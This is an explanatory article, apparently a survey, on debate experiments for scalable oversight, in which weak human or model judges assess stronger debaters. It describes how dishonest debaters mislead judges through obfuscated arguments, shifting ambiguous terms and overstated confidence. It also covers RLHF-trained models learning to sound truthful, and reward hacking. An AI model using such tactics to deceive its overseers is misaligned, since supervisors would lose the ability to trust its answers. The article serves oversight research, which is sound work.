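# Human and Weak-Model Judges in AI Debate Experiments

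## What does a debate experiment with a weaker judge test?

Debate is one of several proposed methods for scalable oversight, which means correctly judging the work of an AI system that is more capable or better informed than its supervisor. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, decides which answer is right. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. In most experiments since then, researchers have assigned the roles of debater and judge to people or existing language models, without training any models, and counted how often the judge picked the right answer.

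### The unreliable expert

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, describe an unreliable expert as one that has access to the truth but may not report it accurately. To the supervisor, a true answer and a merely plausible one look the same. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training language models, does not solve this problem and may make it worse. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and the model is trained to produce outputs that earn high ratings. Michael and colleagues point out that if the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is.

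An expert model can fail to share what it knows without being malicious. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, gives the example of GPT-3, a language model trained on a great deal of medical text. GPT-3 could probably have given better health advice than strangers on the internet, but when asked for advice, it tended to continue the conversation as a random internet user might. People couldn't get the best advice the model was capable of giving, and someone with no medical knowledge had no obvious way to tell how much better that advice would have been.

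### The proposal of 2018

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed letting a second AI system do part of the checking. Both agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true thing. That agent wins and the other loses. In an OpenAI post of the same name (2018), Amodei and Irving compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses, who understand the matter better than the jurors do.

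Debate is a training method. Two copies of a model debate each other many times, and training reinforces whatever wins, much as programs have learned chess and Go. People don't have to judge every round, because another model can learn to predict their verdicts. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Whether this is true in a given setting is, in their view, an empirical question. If it is, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium of the game (where neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy). In their example, two agents debate where someone should go on vacation. One says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for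 Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who knew none of this beforehand can still follow the exchange. The exchange follows only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but because each agent picks its strongest reply, that path is evidence about the ones they didn't take.

The mathematical form of the argument replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question q. If a single agent supplies evidence x and H checks it, they can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", the class NP. Adding an opponent lets them settle questions of the form "there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every", and with polynomially many statements,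 perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

Counting primes shows how debate can help a weaker judge. One agent states how many primes lie below a very large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent says which. They repeat this process on that half until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and one primality check, but a competent opponent could expose any false total.

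Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. It assumes perfect play and a judge that never makes a mistake on the final small step, but people may favour what they already believe or fail to follow an argument that uses concepts they lack. They also concede that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous.

In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers, so neither has to lie, but most later experiments usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. Irving and colleagues defended assigning answers in their own tests by arguing that if the honest agent beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would become honest. This argument requires the honest agent to beat every possible liar. An experiment tests it only against the liar the researchers have available, and a better one may exist.

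### Checking the judge

An experiment on judging an expert whom nobody can check still needs a way to check the judge. Cotra's essay proposed one, called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a second group, the experts. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the result. In one of Cotra's examples, people who know only one of two languages try to get translations from a model that are as good as those fluent speakers of both could get from it.

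Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested a simplified version of the idea. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and known answers to multiple-choice questions replaced the experts. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The other set was about long stories that participants had five minutes to consult.

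| | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

So people working with an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. The conditions favored the participants, because Bowman and colleagues revealed the right answer after each question, which no real supervisor of a superhuman system could count on. Even so, participants sometimes accepted false claims that the assistant made confidently. The experiment also tested a conversation with one assistant, not a debate. Bowman and colleagues remark that prompting can approximate debate, but that the full protocol needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other.

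Debate experiments adopted questions with known answers, which makes the experiments easy to score. This also limits them to questions that somebody can already answer, so any conclusion about questions that no human expert can answer is an extrapolation.

### Two ways to make a judge weaker

The judge must be at a disadvantage to the debaters, so researchers have either hidden information from the judge or chosen a judge less capable than the debaters.

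Irving and colleagues suggested hiding information from the judge because few systems in 2018 outclassed people at anything. They replaced "thinks better" with "knows more", and in their one small test the debaters saw a whole image while the judge saw only a few of its pixels. Michael and colleagues did the same with text, as did Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In both studies, the debaters read a story and the judge sees only the short passages they quote. This setup is called information asymmetry. The judge may be as clever as the debaters, and in some of Khan and colleagues' debates the same model, GPT-4-Turbo, served as both debaters and the judge.

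In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used both methods. They hid the article from the judge on reading tasks, but hid nothing on mathematics, logic and science questions, where weaker models such as GPT-3.5 judged debates between copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also paired strong debaters with weaker judges, on programming problems and logic puzzles that both could see. Weaker models and people with no expertise in the subject judged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

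Hiding a text from the judge creates a known gap between the judge and the debaters. But the debaters can close much of it by showing the judge the right passage, and a good search tool might do nearly as well. A gap in capability looks more like the one people would face with a superhuman system, but it is harder to measure, and Carro and colleagues had to rely on public benchmark rankings. Geoffrey Irving raised this difficulty in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, asking, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" A result obtained with one kind of gap may not hold for the other.

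### The QuALITY questions

Many of the hidden-text experiments use the same dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It contains 6,737 four-choice questions about stories and articles that average some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). To find the difficult questions, Pang, Parrish and colleagues gave five people 40 seconds with the text and 5 more to choose an answer. A question went into the hard subset if most of these people got it wrong while readers with unlimited time settled on the right answer. The subset has 3,360 questions, about half the total. On a sample of questions, the majority vote of three new readers with no time limit was right 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on hard questions.

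Michael and colleagues narrowed the set further, to hard questions about science fiction stories that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and that a sentence or two of the text could not settle. Then they cut the four answers to two, the right one and the wrong one that readers had most often picked as the best distractor. Khan and colleagues did the same, while Kenton and colleagues chose the wrong answer at random. Guessing between two answers gives an average score of 50% instead of 25%, so the results have to be read against that higher baseline. A tempting wrong answer also gives the dishonest debater a plausible case to argue, which a random one may not.

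Questions about fiction suit these experiments because a human judge cannot know the answer beforehand. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge was between 45% and 55% confident at the start.

### One question under two protocols

In an invented story, a freighter is waiting to leave a moon. The navigator delays the launch by an hour, telling the captain that the fuel gauge looks wrong. Several pages earlier, the navigator read the gauge, found it in order, and then noticed a child hiding in the hold. The question is why the navigator delays the launch, and the possible answers are (A) the child needs time to get off and (B) the gauge is faulty. A reader with 40 seconds who searches for "gauge" will probably choose B.

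A debate on this question runs as follows:

1. The experimenter gives both debaters the story and assigns one of them A and the other B. The judge receives only the question and the two answers.
2. Each debater writes an opening argument without seeing the other's. The debater for A quotes the passage about the child, and the debater for B quotes the remark to the captain. Software compares every quotation with the story and marks the exact matches, so a debater may misread the text but cannot pass off invented text as verified.
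3. Each debater reads the other's opening and replies. The debater for A now quotes the earlier gauge reading and argues that the remark to the captain was an excuse. The debater for B answers that a gauge can fail between one reading and the next.
4. After the last round the judge chooses an answer, usually with a stated confidence, and the experimenter compares the choice with the answer key.

Khan and colleagues fixed the length of debates at three rounds. Michael and colleagues let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop, but deducted a small amount from the judge's score for each extra round.

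In a consultancy, a coin toss decides which answer a single expert, the consultant, must defend. The judge does not know the result. If the consultant is assigned A, it quotes the child and the earlier gauge reading, and the judge will probably get the question right. If it is assigned B, it quotes the remark to the captain and leaves out the rest. The judge can ask whether the navigator ever checked the gauge, but the consultant can answer vaguely, and nobody else who has read the story is there to challenge it. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues allow a consultant twice as many words per turn as a debater, so that the judge reads the same amount in both formats.

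The consultancy score averages over honest and dishonest consultants. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50%, and one who was right 90% of the time with honest consultants and 50% of the time with dishonest ones would score 70%. Michael and colleagues designed the protocol as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model misleads its rater half the time. In a variant called open consultancy, the expert chooses which answer to argue for. Researchers disagree about whether the assigned version is a fair comparison for debate.

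### Baselines and the gap recovered

A score of 80% after a debate means little unless we know what the judge would have scored without the debate. The unaided baseline, which Khan and colleagues call the naive judge, is the judge's accuracy when it answers without an expert's help. This baseline matters most when the judge is a language model, because its training data may include the story being debated. Carro and colleagues obtain a similar figure by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

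The full-information baseline is the judge's accuracy when it can read the source text. Khan and colleagues treat it as a reasonable upper bound on what a judge without the text can achieve. If the judge sees all the evidence anyway, the two baselines are the same, and the researcher needs another upper bound, such as the stronger model's own accuracy.

With a lower and an upper baseline one can work out what share of the distance between them a protocol closes:

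gap recovered = (protocol − lower) / (upper − lower)

Suppose a judge scores 50% unaided, 90% with the full text and 80% after debates. Debate then recovers (80 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 75%, of the gap between the unaided and full-text baselines. If the same judge scores 70% after consultancies, consultancy recovers 50%. These figures depend heavily on the choice of baselines. The same debates recover (80 − 70) / (90 − 70), or 50%, if consultancy is the lower baseline. Chance also has a larger effect when the baselines are close together. If they are 75% and 80%, a random change of two percentage points in the judge's score shifts the result by 40 percentage points.

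The measure comes from research on a related problem. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels produced by weak ones, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same formula. All three numbers in the formula measure models after training. In a typical debate experiment, they measure a judge, and no model has been trained on the judge's verdicts.

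### Three claims

"Debate works" can mean that debate beats consultancy, that debate beats the unaided judge, or that training on debate produces a more truthful model. Reports often confuse these claims. Quanta Magazine wrote of Kenton and colleagues' study that across all tasks "debate always led to more accuracy". That was true compared with consultancy, but Kenton and colleagues found mixed results compared with judges who answered the question themselves, wherever the judge saw the same material as the debaters.

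Comparing debate with consultancy measures what an opponent adds, but not whether the judge should listen to experts at all. Suppose a judge scores 60% after consultancies, 70% after debates and 75% alone. Debate beats consultancy by ten points, but the judge is most accurate without either. Kenton and colleagues therefore regard a win over consultancy as encouraging but weak evidence. In their view, strong evidence would be debate clearly beating the unaided judge, or even matching a judge who has read the article.

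Testing the claim about training means measuring the quality of the 2018 system's answers after training, because that system ends up answering without any debate. The judge's accuracy during training is only a means to that quality. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged in training, and they offer their own results, from models they prompted but did not train, as a proxy. Elasky and colleagues ask whether debate gives a weak judge more accurate labels to use as rewards, which they call a narrower prerequisite for the larger safety argument.

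*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a test of the larger claim. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater. The rewards in this test come from a weaker model that stays fixed during training, so the debaters have ample opportunity to find its blind spots. A judge that does well with today's prompted debaters could do badly with debaters trained against it for thousands of rounds. The reverse is also possible, because training may produce an honest debater that argues far better than a prompted one.

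## What did the first experiments find?

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment to test their proposal. They used pictures of digits instead of natural language because language models were too weak to argue, and the results were encouraging. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tried debates made of quoted sentences, debates between people about physics, and written arguments about stories, with much less encouraging results.

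### Six pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to name a digit from six of its bright pixels, picked at random. It was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two agents saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels until the judge had seen six. The judge then chose whichever digit it scored higher. The honest agent won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels instead of six, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

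The agents were untrained. Before each move, a search program played out 10,000 possible continuations and used the judge to evaluate how each would end. The scoring favoured the liar, because Irving and colleagues ran a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them fooled the judge.

The liar had to name its digit before the first move. Without that rule, the liar could switch digits during the game and won if the judge made any wrong guess. The judge's accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. When the liar had to name its digit first, most of its successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest agent could have refuted an 8 by pointing to a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules allowed agents to show only bright pixels.

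These results are weak evidence about debates in language. The liar could mislead only by choosing which true pixels to reveal, while a debater using words can also invent facts or dodge a question. The agents could also rehearse every move against the judge, which nobody can do with a person. Because the baseline used random pixels, the experiment does not separate the benefit of having an opponent from the benefit of having anyone choose the pixels. In the OpenAI post, Irving and colleagues call the experiments "quite preliminary" and suggest they worked because an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. Nobody knew whether the same was true of arguments.

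Irving and colleagues also played a version with people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and could say anything about it to a judge who could not see it, but each could reveal only one pixel. If the honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, the liar might answer that it is a blade of grass. The honest debater then points out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle, and eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals. The honest player usually won, even though the players typically limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to give the liar time to think. These games were informal, and Irving and colleagues give no win rates.

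### Sentences chosen to persuade

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, used sentences as evidence instead of pixels. Their judge was a model trained to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage. Each possible answer had its own agent, which looked for the sentences that would most raise the judge's confidence in that answer. Some agents tested every sentence on the judge, and others learned to predict how sentences would affect it. People then replaced the model as judge.

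In one test, people saw a question from a set of English exams for Chinese students, its four answers, and one sentence chosen by an agent. With the most effective agent, they picked the answer it supported 74.6% of the time when that answer was right and 31.1% of the time when it was wrong. Without a sentence, the figures were 52.5% and 15.8%. The agent's sentence therefore made people more likely to pick the answer it supported, by about 22 percentage points for right answers and 15 for wrong ones.

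In a second test, people saw the sentences from all the competing agents together, about a fifth of the passage. At best they answered 73.2% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 52.5% when they saw no passage and 82.3% when they read all of it, which closes 69% of the gap. But people scored 69.7%, closing 58% of the gap, when a simple program picked the sentences most similar to the question, without supporting any answer. With only 100 questions, the difference between 73.2% and 69.7% could easily be chance. On a second set of questions, about dialogues, people scored 79.1% with the same kind of program and between 70.0% and 83.8% with the agents.

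People could answer many questions from a small part of the text, even when most of the agents choosing that part were supporting wrong answers. But most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing relevant sentences, which a search tool could also supply. The agents also only quoted the text, without making arguments or answering one another's points in words.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, people at OpenAI played all the roles in a series of debates, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but mislead most people. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One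 debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one.

The team first planned to show transcripts to many crowd workers and compare their accuracy with that of answers given without help and answers given after a single explanation that might be right or wrong. They dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. But debates also failed to work reliably with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team then set a stricter standard. Judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, and participants should feel that dishonesty was a real handicap. Whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the team changed the rules. The table lists the main changes from this work and from its continuation, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*.

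| What the dishonest debater could do | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Ignore questions, or pretend not to understand them | Debaters object to specific claims, and the next round covers only one objection |
| Make true claims that together give a misleading picture | Both sides build their own case, and can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Change the meaning of a term between rounds | Debaters can cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent |
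| Return to the same point forever | Choosing the next point costs part of a debater's score |
| Overstate its certainty | Scores depend on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

The last rule is needed because an honest debater may be unsure. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar says 99.99%, the liar will look more accurate than the honest debater 98% of the time.

Ambiguity caused more trouble. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make water spill. An increase in the total displacement would, but there isn't one. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater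 could choose the meaning that made that step true, and explaining the trick took more words than the format allowed.

Cross-examination deals with this by asking the liar what "the iceberg" means before the liar knows which step the honest debater will attack. If the liar gives the same meaning for every step, one of the steps is false. If the meanings differ, the honest debater can quote them to the judge. Human debaters can't be copied at the moment they make a statement, as a program can, so they went back and replayed the debate if an answer surprised them. The team also proposed, but had not tested, a version that brought in a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds.

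Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped, but they published no accuracy figures, and the people who designed the rules also ran the debates. Their failures are more informative than their successes, because one dishonest strategy that wins reliably is enough to show that a set of rules doesn't work, whereas honest debaters may be winning only because nobody has found such a strategy yet.

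### An error neither debater can find

One dishonest strategy survived all the rule changes. The dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains a mistake, but neither debater knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses factoring. Take a number N with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that N is not prime, so both debaters know it has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The liar can still argue that N is prime:

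1. If N were not prime, it would have a factor no larger than its square root.
2. The liar splits the numbers from 2 to the square root into two ranges that are equally likely to contain the factor, and claims that neither does. One of these claims is false.
3. The honest debater has to challenge one of the claims but cannot tell which is false, so it guesses.
4. The liar splits the challenged range in two, and they continue in the same way.

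Each guess has a 50% chance of picking the half without the factor. After ten rounds, the chance that the range in dispute still contains the factor is 1 in 1,024. By the time the range is small enough for the judge to check, the liar's claim about it is almost certainly true, so the honest debater loses. The prime-counting debate in the 2018 proposal has the same structure, but there the opponent had unlimited computing power and always knew which half's count was false.

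A judge might cope with this case, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor therefore proves little. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by their physics debates, where they could construct such arguments for every question they had studied. The liar picks a related claim that would support the wrong answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about a 50% chance of being true. If the claim is true, the liar has something true to defend, and if it is false and nobody notices, the liar gains a false premise. After enough repetitions, the liar is either defending a truth or has enough false premises to prove almost anything.

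The judge cannot reject all long arguments, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest debater can claim that such an argument must contain a mistake they can't locate, which is also what an honest debater would say about an obfuscated argument. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote for comparison, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to rule correctly, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

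The debaters also can't always write out the whole argument for someone to check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version a person can follow may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own reasoning is short. Debate was supposed to avoid this problem by examining only one path through the argument, but that works only if the honest debater knows which path leads to the mistake.

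The physics examples come from a small group, and Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors. They are also less sure that the strategy helps a liar in free-form debate, where easier tricks are available. Still, the problem undermines the original theory, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Protocols for stable arguments

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, still breaks its claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, now states how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. At the end, a human judgment replaces the estimate.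 The prover earns points for correctly identifying errors in the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims and both debaters know that exactly one is false, but not which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Because the prover doesn't know which one is false, the subclaim it picks is probably true. The estimate is then off by only ten percentage points, so the prover gains little by hiding the error.

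An honest prover can also lose under these rules, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. To guarantee that honesty wins, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the prover can answer all the subclaims and that its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn the conclusion, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. For an argument with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

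If the argument is not stable, the protocol still constrains a dishonest prover, but it may reject a true claim. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover if each step has few subclaims, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step. The first preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 version corrects this.

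*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The first debater states which subclaims are true. The second either shows that the argument is too fragile, in which case the first debater loses, or randomly picks a subclaim for the next round, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. In the example of the studies, the second debater picks one of the favourable studies. If the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the favourable studies must be wrong, so each pick has at least a 1 in 4 chance of being a false subclaim.

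With three levels of subclaims, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of exposing a lie, and 300 independent debates would expose it more than 99% of the time. If each claim rested on 99 studies, checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgments. The guarantee holds for every question, whereas the 2025 guarantee held only on average across many questions. Each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does.

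But the protocol rejects a claim that 50 of 99 studies support, even if it is true, because one bad study would reverse the result. Li and colleagues prove that better rules alone cannot avoid this. Any protocol that treats human judgments as a black box needs about as many of them as theirs does. The two protocols therefore stop a liar from winning with an obfuscated argument, but they do not help establish true conclusions that can only be reached by a long chain of steps. Both papers are theoretical, and it is still unknown how many practically important questions have stable arguments.

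### Two null results with written arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) collected answers from 194 crowd workers for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, whereas the OpenAI team had relied on a few committed participants. The questions came from a draft of QuALITY, and each had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and wrote 2,944 arguments, half of them for right answers. Each argument was up to 500 characters long and included one to three short quotations (snippets). Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had argued for, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

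The judges had 90 seconds with the full story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the story. Three people judged each question in each condition.

Neither writer in this study answered the other's case, and Parrish and colleagues thought this might be why the arguments did not help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they hired writers to add a counter-argument to each argument. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges could abstain, and the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for judges who were less than 60% sure.

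| | Single-turn | Two-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 68.0% | not tested |
| Story and snippets | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 71.7% | 72.8% |
| The same, with counter-arguments | not tested | 72.2% |

The single-turn figures are for the roughly half of questions whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On the remaining questions, too, judges did no better with arguments than with snippets alone. The two-turn figures are the share of all judgments that were correct, counting abstentions as not correct. In that study, the share of wrong answers was about 17% without arguments and about 20% with them, but the differences were not statistically significant. When Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses so that judges did best to abstain unless they were 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was about 13% with or without arguments.

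The researchers considered several explanations. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey after the single-turn study, 21 had decided to ignore the arguments, probably because some of the arguments had misled them. These judges were no more or less accurate than the others. Time pressure is another possible explanation, although limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds had made little difference in a pilot, and the five-minute limit did not help either. Poor writing also seems an unlikely explanation, because raters gave a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10, and most counter-arguments in the sample clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

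Parrish and colleagues put more weight on the questions. Some asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a reasonable person could defend either answer. Two turns may also be too few for a real exchange, but the number of turns alone may matter little. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models.

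The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Judges who read no arguments still saw the snippets that writers on both sides had selected, and in the single-turn study those snippets raised accuracy by about five points. Both studies therefore measured what written arguments add to well-chosen quotations, for judges who could also search the story. They provide little evidence about judges who depend on the debaters for all their information. As in Perez and colleagues' experiment, most of the benefit came from selecting the right passages.

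Michael and colleagues obtained the first positive result with human debaters in 2023, after they hid the story from the judge, chose questions more strictly and let the judge question the debaters. They also used a different baseline, consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side. Parrish and colleagues' baseline judges saw no arguments but had quotations from both sides. Because these changes came together, comparing the two studies cannot show which of them mattered.

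Barnes and colleagues had also tried questions about hidden texts, but chose physics because it requires the judge to reason with unfamiliar concepts. Many later experiments returned to hidden texts, where the right quotation can often settle the question. These experiments are therefore a poor test of whether debate still works when debaters use obfuscated arguments.

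## Why did debates between skilled people help?

Michael and colleagues collected their debates at New York University between February and August 2023. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. Samuel Bowman, a co-author, explained in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that people played the experts because language models could barely answer questions about long stories at the time.

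### A judge who pays to continue

A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of verified quotations from the hidden story. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the quotations in one round could reveal at most 1.8% of a story of average length.

After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer, which the debaters saw, and then ended the debate or asked for another round. In pilots without questions from a judge, debaters repeated the same points, or stopped too early because the honest debater overestimated how clear the case was. The software held back each speech until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed who they were.

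A scoring rule told judges when to stop:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge continued. Suppose a judge continues twice and finishes with 90% on the right answer. Log₂(0.9) is −0.15 and the penalty is 0.10, so the score is −0.25. A judge who gives each answer 50% and stops at once scores log₂(0.5), or −1.

If the judge in the example had put the 90% on the wrong answer, p would be 0.1 and the score −3.42. A judge who is right in nine out of ten such cases averages −0.57, and stating any other probability would lower that average. Judges therefore score best on average by reporting what they believe. The penalty for continuing is small. For a judge at 90% confidence, a rise of two percentage points is enough to offset the penalty for another round.

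Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. There was no penalty for length, because a penalty might have led debaters who expected to lose to try to lose quickly. Only the judge could end a debate, so a dishonest debater always had to allow for another reply from the opponent. In the earlier one-turn and two-turn studies, writers knew when the exchange would stop. Michael and colleagues think this difference may be one reason their debates helped and the earlier ones did not.

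### The results

The team collected 413 sessions in four conditions, and people judged every session. In two of the conditions, GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Its prompt included instructions and two sample transcripts.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
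| Information per round (bits) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04). If the two protocols were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human condition.

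Even a perfect judge would not have reached 100% accuracy, because some questions were faulty. In one debate, about the specialties of two doctors, neither answer was right, and the debaters argued about what the question writer must have been thinking. Michael and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 92.5% from the debaters' ratings of the questions. With 50% as the lower baseline, human debate recovered 80% of the gap to that ceiling and human consultancy recovered 56%.

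Debates also needed less evidence from the story. Debaters revealed 3.5% of it on average and consultants 5.8%. Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds, but each round of debate contained more text. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average text per round gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy, so judges read about a tenth less in debates.

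The information figures look strangely low beside the accuracy figures. A judge who moves from 50% to complete certainty in the right answer gains one bit, but judges in three of the conditions gained almost nothing per round even though they chose the right answer at least 74% of the time. This can happen because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who always finished 99% sure and was right 84% of the time would average −1.08 even without the penalty for continuing, which is worse than the −1 for always saying 50%. In every condition except human debate, judges would have scored better on average by saying 50% at the start and stopping.

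Judges of human debates were also better calibrated. Michael and colleagues grouped the judges' final verdicts into ten-point confidence bands and compared the confidence in each band with the share of verdicts that were right. The average gap was 11 percentage points in human debates and 16 or 17 in the other conditions. Below 90% confidence, judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every condition. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

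Confident errors matter more for oversight than average accuracy does. A supervisor can set an answer aside if the judge knows that the debate failed to settle the question, but can't tell a confident error from a confident correct answer. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* reports that judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions, even though the participants had practised for several hours a week over several months. Bowman found this worrying and saw no easy way left to make the method really robust.

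### Why Pashkov sold the guns

Michael and colleagues published transcripts of one question under all four conditions. They picked it to show a debate that worked and a consultancy that didn't, so it illustrates how consultancy can fail but not how often. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story *The Cool War*, sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The right answer is that he wants to use the agents as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans.

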